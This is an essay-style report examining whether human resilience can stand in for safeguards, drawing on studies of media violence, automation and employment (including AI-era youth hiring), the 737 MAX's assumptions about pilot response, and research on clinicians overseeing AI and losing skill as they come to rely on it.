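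Studies that follow children over time also disagree. One team began with 875 third-graders in upstate New York and found that those who preferred violent programmes at age 8 were more aggressive at 19 and had committed more serious crimes by 30. Another team followed several hundred children in two Midwestern cities for three years. Once the team allowed for family background and earlier aggression, the link between violent television and aggression was too small to distinguish from chance. The team concluded that its results did not support a causal effect, but the psychologist Rowell Huesmann and his colleagues pointed out that most of the remaining links still tied more violent viewing to more aggression.

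The psychologist Jonathan Freedman, the best-known sceptic, argues that violent clips are often more exciting than the films researchers compare them with. His favourite example is an experiment that compared a bloody prize fight with a dull film about canal boats. By his count, reported in The Nation's *Screen Rage*, only 37 per cent of the experiments support the idea that media violence makes people more violent. However, if violence had no effect and the experiments were sound, about one in forty would find a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. Many small experiments on a weak effect would be expected to produce a figure of roughly 37 per cent. The figure could also come from biased experiments, as Freedman thinks, or from journals preferring to publish positive results.

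According to Gentile, meta-analyses usually find that media violence has a small to moderate effect on aggression, even when critics conduct them. Researchers disagree largely about how to interpret the size of this effect. The studies count pressing a button for longer, hitting a doll and shouting in a playground as aggression, and few measure serious violence. Most researchers on both sides accept that media violence accounts for only a small part of the differences in how violent young people are.

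Even if Freedman is right, his position does not support catharsis. He thinks violent programmes do little harm because they have little effect on anyone's aggression, so no inborn outlet is needed to explain why they do so little.

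## Automation and jobs: workers adapt and wants never run out

Automation is a fairer test of the natural-resilience argument than television, because few people dispute that machines take jobs. Most of the workforce has come through earlier rounds of job losses.

The argument relies on people having unlimited wants and being able to learn new work. When a machine makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else. Somebody has to produce it, and those who lost the old jobs can learn to do so. Careful supporters don't claim to know what the new jobs will be. Mokyr (2013), in *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, recalls that a century earlier people wondered what would happen to workers who could no longer find farm work, and that none of them could have imagined a video game programmer. If he is right, failing to think of future jobs is poor evidence that there won't be any.

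In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman applies the same reasoning to AI. He expects "whole classes of jobs going away" but thinks people will find "new things to do and new things to want". He cites the way jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution as a precedent.

The amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, but people who fear that work will run out often assume it is, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for everyone else. Economists rightly call this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy. But it doesn't follow that the amount of work will always grow enough to employ everybody at a decent wage.

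### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It described revolutions in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They thought people would still want things but would be unable to buy them without wages, so they asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

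Later that year Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and the leader of the car workers' union. Their 1966 report concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. They thought the government could prevent mass unemployment by making sure purchasing power grew as fast as the economy's capacity to produce. Events soon seemed to support them. Unemployment fell from nearly 7 per cent in 1961 to below 4 per cent in 1966, after a large tax cut and with the Vietnam War adding to government spending.

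However, the commission recommended a minimum income for families, public jobs for people no one else would hire, two free years of college and a better job-matching service, rather than relying on workers' natural adaptability. So the two sides disagreed about whether work was disappearing but largely agreed that people needed an income floor while the economy changed.

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the labour economist David Autor argued that commentators notice the tasks machines take over and overlook how machines can make the remaining human tasks more valuable. One of his examples is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet there were slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more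 of their time selling services. Since then, customers have moved to banking by phone and the number of tellers has fallen steeply, so this kind of recovery may not last.

### How lost jobs come back

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic mechanism. Suppose 100 workers each earn $1,000 a week and together make 10,000 shirts a week. Wages are the only cost, so a shirt sells for $10. A new machine doubles each worker's output but adds $1 to the cost of each shirt. The wage cost of a shirt falls from $10 to $5, and competition brings the price down to $6.

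If customers still wanted only 10,000 shirts, 50 workers would lose their jobs. But at the lower price they buy 14,000, which takes 70 workers. Customers now spend $84,000 a week on shirts instead of $100,000. They spend the other $16,000 on haircuts and restaurant meals, which pays for 16 jobs at the same wage. The people who build and maintain the machines receive $14,000, enough for 14 more jobs. That makes 70 + 16 + 14 = 100 jobs, as before, and customers have more shirts, haircuts and restaurant meals.

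The total returns to 100 because every dollar that customers spend in this example becomes somebody's wages. This requires the shirt company to pass its savings on to customers, who must then spend them on things that people make. The 30 former shirt workers must also be able to cut hair or repair machines, in a town where someone will pay them for it. Unlimited wants make it likely that customers will spend their savings, and adaptability helps the shirt workers retrain. Neither trait makes a company cut its prices or stops customers from spending their savings on something another machine has made.

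Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Over the next three years, the firms expected AI to make them more productive and moderately reduce employment, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, much of the gain will go to profits or wages rather than to customers. Spending by shareholders might still bring back the lost jobs, but this is less certain because rich households tend to save more of any extra income.

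Over the long run, new jobs have replaced those lost. Autor reports that farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, without leaving the other 39 per cent out of work. About 69 million Americans had jobs when *The Triple Revolution* appeared, and about 149 million did in 2015. The population also grew, but the share of adults in work still rose from about 56 to 59 per cent, as more women took paid jobs. Autor and his colleagues later estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against the memorandum's forecast, at least for the fifty years that followed it.

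Employment totals can't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. If a 50-year-old machinist never works again and a school-leaver becomes a programmer, the total stays the same.

### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. A caller told the operator which number they wanted, and she connected the lines by plugging a cable into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, replaced its operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to the operators and to the young women who might otherwise have taken the job.

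Because AT&T converted cities to dialling at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not. Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, but it did not reduce the overall employment of later cohorts of young women, because growth in clerical and lower-skilled service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, made up for the loss.

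The operators themselves were harder to trace because many women changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to follow them from one census to the next. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had switched to dialling were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

Both results can be true of the same city. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 young women work in 1920, 200 of them as operators. Dialling eliminates 150 of the operators' jobs.

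| | City that switches to dialling | Similar city that keeps its switchboards |
|---|---|---|
| Young women in work, 1920 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Young women in work, 1930 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Of 150 operators from 1920, number no longer working in 1930 | 60 | 45 |

Even in the city that doesn't adopt dialling, 45 of the operators stop working, because many women at the time left work when they married. Dialling accounts for the other 15 who stop, and perhaps for a pay cut among the 90 who still have jobs. These losses don't affect the figure for young women in 1930, since most of the former operators are too old by then to be included in it. An economist who looked only at that figure would conclude that automation had done no harm.

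The young women's experience is good evidence that an economy can absorb the loss of a large occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, add that local economies can adjust "over relatively short horizons". But these women also benefited from conditions that had nothing to do with their adaptability. Clerical employers wanted people who could spell and type, and the country was building high schools rapidly. About 9 per cent of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940. AT&T also moved slowly, and did not close its last manual exchange until 1978. Workers' ability to adapt would have faced a much harder test if the company had replaced every operator in the country within two years.

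The evidence about individual operators could not have come in time to help them, because the US government keeps named census records closed for 72 years and the 1940 returns became public only in 2012. But officials in the 1920s could have surveyed the women who had just lost their jobs, at comparatively little expense.

### Long losses for displaced workers

Better records exist for workers in the 1980s. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used administrative data from Pennsylvania to study people who had spent at least six years with an employer and lost their jobs when that employer was in trouble. They compared these workers with similar people who stayed in work. Five or more years later, the displaced workers still earned about 25 per cent less per year than they would have otherwise.

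Everyone in the sample had some earnings in every year, so they had all adapted, if adapting means having work. A man who has spent twenty years at a steelworks knows its furnaces and has seniority there, but neither is worth much to another employer. The study doesn't isolate the effects of automation, because Pennsylvania's heavy industry was also losing out to imports, and many of these workers lost their jobs around a deep recession, when good jobs were unusually hard to find. But a worker whose skills have lost their value faces much the same problem whether the cause is a machine or a foreign competitor.

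Large groups can also wait a long time for the benefits of a new technology. The economic historian Robert Allen describes such a period in *Engels' Pause* (2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen estimates that between 1800 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 37 per cent and the rate of profit doubled, while real wages stagnated. He thinks the new machinery made capital scarce and profitable, and that wages began to keep up with output only once investment had met the demand for capital. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, has produced more optimistic wage figures, so the length of the pause is disputed.

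If Allen is right, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have reached 55 before wages began to rise in line with output. Altman's precedent therefore supports the claim that people eventually found new things to do, but it offers little assurance that they will be better off soon. A government that relied on it would still have to decide how people should live in the meantime.

People also differ in how well they can adapt, and researchers have begun to study this before the job losses arrive. A research review by Brookings, an American policy institute, cites work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which are more likely to adapt if they lose jobs to it. This seems more useful than general claims about human adaptability, because it could help a government decide where to spend on support.

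### Employment since ChatGPT

With AI, the early signs are almost the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. Established workers have mostly kept their jobs, and young people are finding it harder to get hired.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers. They find no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. It comes mainly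 from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

A gap like this can overstate the harm. It widens whenever a young person who would have gone into customer service becomes an electrician instead, even though that person has adapted, just as the young women of the 1920s and 1930s did. To tell whether the young are coping, researchers need to know whether the people missing from exposed occupations are working elsewhere, and for what pay. Even those who recover from a bad start can earn less for years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated from college in a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

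The type of knowledge a job needs also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen for young people in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from practice. This is reassuring for the experienced workers, but they learned their trade in junior jobs. If employers stop hiring beginners, they may have trouble finding experienced people in fifteen years, but no single employer has much reason to train workers who may leave for another.

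AI may not have caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive, and that the gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. Remote work is another possible explanation, because AI can often help with jobs that people can do at home on a screen, and managers may not want to train beginners by video call. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the pattern when they control for remote work, but Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler reach a different answer using 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries. Once they separate the two influences, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI largely disappears, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*.

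A Swedish study covering the country's whole workforce supports the case against AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The study compared occupations within the same employer, so the difference can't be explained by exposed firms doing badly. One of the researchers, Magnus Lodefalk, thinks generative AI is partly responsible, though the study attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

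In France, too, the change is in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It also finds that fewer contracts are ending, and that firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as other firms. A company that goes from hiring and losing ten people a year to hiring and losing seven keeps the same headcount, but three fewer applicants get jobs there each year.

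Evidence that AI has reduced hiring is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (November 2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022, regardless of exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada does find that the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed occupations, mainly because unemployed people there have more trouble getting hired. But it measures the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

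Call centres are a harder case for the optimists, because the whole occupation is shrinking. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, better-paid office jobs are still growing, as optimists predict, but few call-centre workers get them. Of those who move, 10.8 per cent go into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures exclude people who didn't find another job.

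The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries, has so far done better. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and its trade association counted about 60,000 new workers that year. AI may even be helping. Fortune (2026) cites research in which a tool that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests AI is now making it easier to trade labour across borders in the same way. If so, some of the Filipino jobs may have come from richer countries, where the worldwide decline began, and growth in the Philippines would be compatible with that decline.

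These studies cover less than four years. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use it only modestly. The lack of mass unemployment so far and the gap among young Americans are therefore both weak evidence about whether workers will cope with much more capable systems.

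### If machines can do the new work too

In the shirt example, 16 of the lost jobs were replaced because customers spent their savings on haircuts and meals, and 14 because someone had to build and maintain the machines. If robots cut the hair and build the machines, the same $30,000 goes to the robots' owners. Customers want as much as before, and the 30 workers are just as willing to learn, but nobody needs to hire them. Unlimited wants guarantee demand for goods and services, but they create demand for human labour only where people are the cheapest or best way to supply what is wanted.

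The economist Wassily Leontief made this point in the 1980s by comparing workers with horses. Farm machinery at first increased the demand for horses, because horses pulled the reapers. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s. Then tractors replaced them, and by 1960 about 3 million were left, even though people wanted more food than ever. People are far more versatile than horses, and they can also vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines. But versatility protects them only while there is some useful task that machines do worse or at greater cost. Mokyr himself notes that machines now do many tasks that people fifty years ago thought machines could not do.

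One reply, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that new technology creates new tasks as well as taking over old ones, and that people have usually had the advantage in the new ones. Autor's figures on new kinds of job support this. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that in the United States the creation of new tasks had slowed over the previous three decades while displacement had sped up. Their reply also assumes that people can do the new tasks better than machines, which is the point in dispute.

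Comparative advantage is a subtler reply, because it applies even if machines are better than people at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 50 letters in an hour, while a person can draft 1 contract or answer 5 letters. In the time the system takes to answer a letter, it could draft 2 contracts, while a person could draft only a fifth of a contract in the time they take to answer one. As long as there isn't enough computing power to do everything, it makes sense to leave the letters to people.

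This is sound economics, but it implies only that people will have work, not that the work will pay enough to live on. Suppose a system can answer 50 letters an hour. If customers competing to use it for contracts push its price to $1,000 an hour, answering a letter by machine costs $20, and a person who answers five letters an hour could earn up to $100 an hour. If computing becomes plentiful and the price is $10 an hour, a letter costs 20 cents and the same person could earn at most $1 an hour. People's wages would therefore depend on how scarce computing power stays, which their ability to learn doesn't affect.

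Some customers will also pay for a human when a machine could do the job, as Altman points out. Fortune also reports that others argue AI's current weaknesses will sustain the call-centre industry, but those weaknesses protect it only while they last.

Autor and Mokyr shift from jobs to income when they address the hardest version of the question. Autor writes that if machines could do nearly all the work, the main economic problem would be distribution rather than scarcity. Mokyr imagines a society in which "most people will only work if they want to", and compares its members to the aristocrats of the past, some of whom wrote novels or did scientific research. He adds that aristocrats lived on income from poor farmers, and that a leisure society might have to radically rethink how it distributes what it produces. Altman likewise expects a richer world to consider policies that it could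 not have considered before.

They may well be right that such a society could be good, but sharing out the income would take taxes, laws and political agreement, all of which are deliberate safeguards. Mokyr's position is therefore fairly close to that of the people who wrote to President Johnson in 1964, who also expected plenty of goods and worried about how anyone without a wage would buy them.

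## Automated machines: an alert person will step in

When a machine takes over a job, a person often stays to watch it. Pilots monitor autopilots, and doctors check the output of diagnostic software. This arrangement relies on that person being alert and sensible enough to notice the machine's errors and correct them. Engineers and legislators have used this version of the natural-resilience argument to decide how many other safeguards a machine needs. It is easier to test than most versions because researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch.

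### Attention during long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a device like a clock, with a hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. Military personnel watched it for two hours and reported each double step they saw. In the results he published in 1948, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour, and then more slowly for the rest of the session. The double steps were easy to see, but the participants had difficulty continuing to look for them.

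Psychologists have observed this decline many times since, but it isn't universal. In an experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men spent two hours watching for occasional signals on a simulated air traffic control display. The men who had 4 or 8 targets to follow did not get worse, but those who had 16 took longer and longer to respond, mainly because a few of their responses became very slow. So a watcher's typical reaction time can look acceptable even when he occasionally has the kind of long lapse that causes accidents.

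Mackworth also found that people did better with shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback on their performance. These remedies are cheap, but an employer who assumes that people are naturally alert has no reason to provide them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, that automation can "expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes the emergencies.

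An operator who has to take over in an emergency needs practice at running the process by hand, but gets little because the machine normally runs it. He also needs to know what the process has been doing for the last few minutes, and if he has only been watching, he may have to work that out while the situation gets worse. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does, he has no good way of telling when one of its decisions is wrong. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

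*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the engineers who try to control human error. They tend to treat differences in how people work as a liability, yet their procedures and machines would seldom work if people did not adjust to circumstances. The paper therefore calls variability "an indispensable asset". This is a fair correction to the view that operators are the weak part of a system, and it is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. People often step in when machines fail, but a designer can't assume that a particular person will do so within a particular number of seconds.

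People are also prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A pilot may overlook a fault because no alarm went off, or follow a computer's bad advice although the instruments contradict it. Unlike a lapse during a long watch, this can happen in the first minute to someone who is alert. Common sense may even recommend trusting a system that is right 99 times in 100, because a busy person does well on average by doing so. The bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the display and whether people have to answer for the result, so organisations can reduce it.

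### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX depended on pilots stepping in. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Most of what follows comes from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's examination of what Boeing had assumed about the crews.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two sensors could activate it. The pilot could stop the movement with switches on the control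 wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the rating determined how much protection the design needed. To reach this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the pressure on the controls. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor and then turning a wheel by hand. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

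The NTSB gives no figure for "immediate". A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. It also found that in 2012, six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was too easy. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor that might cause MCAS to move it. The test pilots faced a single problem, clearly signalled by the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls and the dropping nose. A faulty sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, and produces warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit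 disagree. Each warning has its own explanation and may call for its own checklist.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the runway, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control how high they were. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died.

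These pilots kept correcting the movement, as Boeing expected, but they did not carry out the runaway procedure. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway from continuous movement, but this movement stopped whenever they corrected it. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they had to diagnose a system they didn't know about while other alarms distracted them.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots what a faulty sensor could do and to emphasise the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of failure and did not recover, even though they discussed the switches and apparently used them. The nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it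 was not working. About half a minute before impact, the crew seem to have turned the electric motor back on, perhaps to get the nose up. MCAS pushed it down again within seconds, and all 157 people on board died.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB was criticizing the assessment, not the pilots. The assessment had relied on pilots to respond promptly and correctly without testing whether they would do so under realistic conditions.

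### The crew that recovered

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After correcting it several times, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain flipped the cutout switches, but when he turned them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once. He flipped them again. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

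Skilled people can rescue a failing system, and this crew did it without knowing that MCAS existed. They also had a lot of help. Boeing had provided switches that disconnected the motor and a wheel that worked without it. The airline had trained them in a procedure that covered the symptom. Indonesian investigators later established that an off-duty pilot qualified on the MAX was travelling in the cockpit, which gave the crew another person to notice problems. The captain also tested the system by briefly returning the switches to normal, which confirmed what was causing the movement.

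Even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed, since they used the switches only after several nose-down movements. The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but the maintenance log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway procedure, so the next day's crew had to solve the same problem from the beginning. Three flights are too few to estimate how often trained crews would succeed, but Boeing's rating was justified only if nearly all of them would.

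### How the rules changed

The NTSB announced seven recommendations to the FAA on 26 September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, considering every alert that might accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as Boeing assumed. It wanted other airliner makers to do the same and the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also called for proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots, which the FAA should then write into its rules. The last two recommendations were to develop a design standard for displays that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alarms sound together, and then to require such displays.

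In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found the existing methods of assessing human error unsatisfactory and called for improvements.

Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors, acted only once each time they showed too steep an angle, and left the pilot able to overpower it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure. The software changes matter most because they make a crash much less likely even if the pilots are slow to react.

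The following month, Congress passed a law that told the FAA to require manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. The law now requires evidence about pilots where it used to accept an assumption. It also barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs after 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX, the aircraft that prompted the law, by then, and Congress exempted them from the deadline in return for other safety improvements to the fleet.

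### How well doctors check AI

Checking an AI system's answer is in some ways easier than flying a damaged aircraft. A doctor doing so usually has minutes rather than seconds, and no alarm is sounding. But the error can be harder to notice, because an AI system can give a wrong answer in fluent, convincing prose, whereas a faulty sensor's reading visibly differs from that of the sensor next to it.

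In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, together with its sources, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

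Physicians who began with the right answer usually kept it when CORA gave a wrong one (31 of 48 cases), but this depended heavily on the citations. When no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may also have been more plausible in other ways. Either way, the physicians were worse at catching errors that a source seemed to support.

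Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to ensure that they catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received correct suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70 per cent consulted it, and those who received flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse about the diagnosis. The comparison group received correct suggestions rather than none, so part of the difference may come from how much those suggestions helped. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

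Other results are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists examined the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's error in only 12. In a heart-disease trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses. The people overseeing the system usually noticed them, and together they and the system made fewer errors overall. Cardiologists described many of the fabrications as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The rate may leave out fabrications that nobody noticed, because it came from cardiologists' own reports.

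It is hard to show that a doctor and an AI system together do better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that compared them. In the first, giving doctors GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI again helped doctors, but the pair did not clearly beat the AI alone.

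An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong. A doctor who reviews every diagnosis catches 60 of the errors, but also overrules 1 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which adds 9 new errors. The total falls from 100 to 49. Now suppose a better system gets only 20 wrong. The same doctor catches 12 and overrules about 10 correct diagnoses, for a total of 18 errors. If errors have become so rare that her attention slips and she catches only 8, the total is 22, more than the 20 the system made without her.

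The reviewer may still be worth having. The errors she catches could be more dangerous than those she introduces, and patients may want a person who answers for the decision. But a hospital can't know whether her review makes patients safer unless it counts both kinds of error, and the results may no longer apply after the software changes.

### Losing the skill to step in

Bainbridge's warning about lack of practice applies to doctors too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work in the three months before the introduction with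 their unaided work in the three months after.

According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the proportion of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The fall may be because the software changes how doctors look at the screen. In another study, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was marking spots for them.

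The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a change in patients could explain the fall. The patients did differ, but one known difference should have raised the detection rate, because the share of men went up and men are more likely than women to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other factors. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

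A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of any type at least 5 millimetres across.

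| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved with AI, and after it was removed they were not significantly better or worse than before they had used it. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while the Norwegians had stopped. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, compared with a fall of 6 points in Poland.

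If the loss is real and temporary, it matters most to a hospital that uses AI routinely and needs doctors to cope when the software fails or misses something. Its doctors would be in the Polish situation, not the Norwegian one. The hospital could keep some examinations free of AI and track what each doctor finds in them. This would give doctors practice and reveal any decline early, but patients in those examinations would lose whatever benefit the software brings. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it.

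### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Governments increasingly require a person to oversee important decisions made with algorithms. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though this requirement does not yet apply. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people from their bodies or faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

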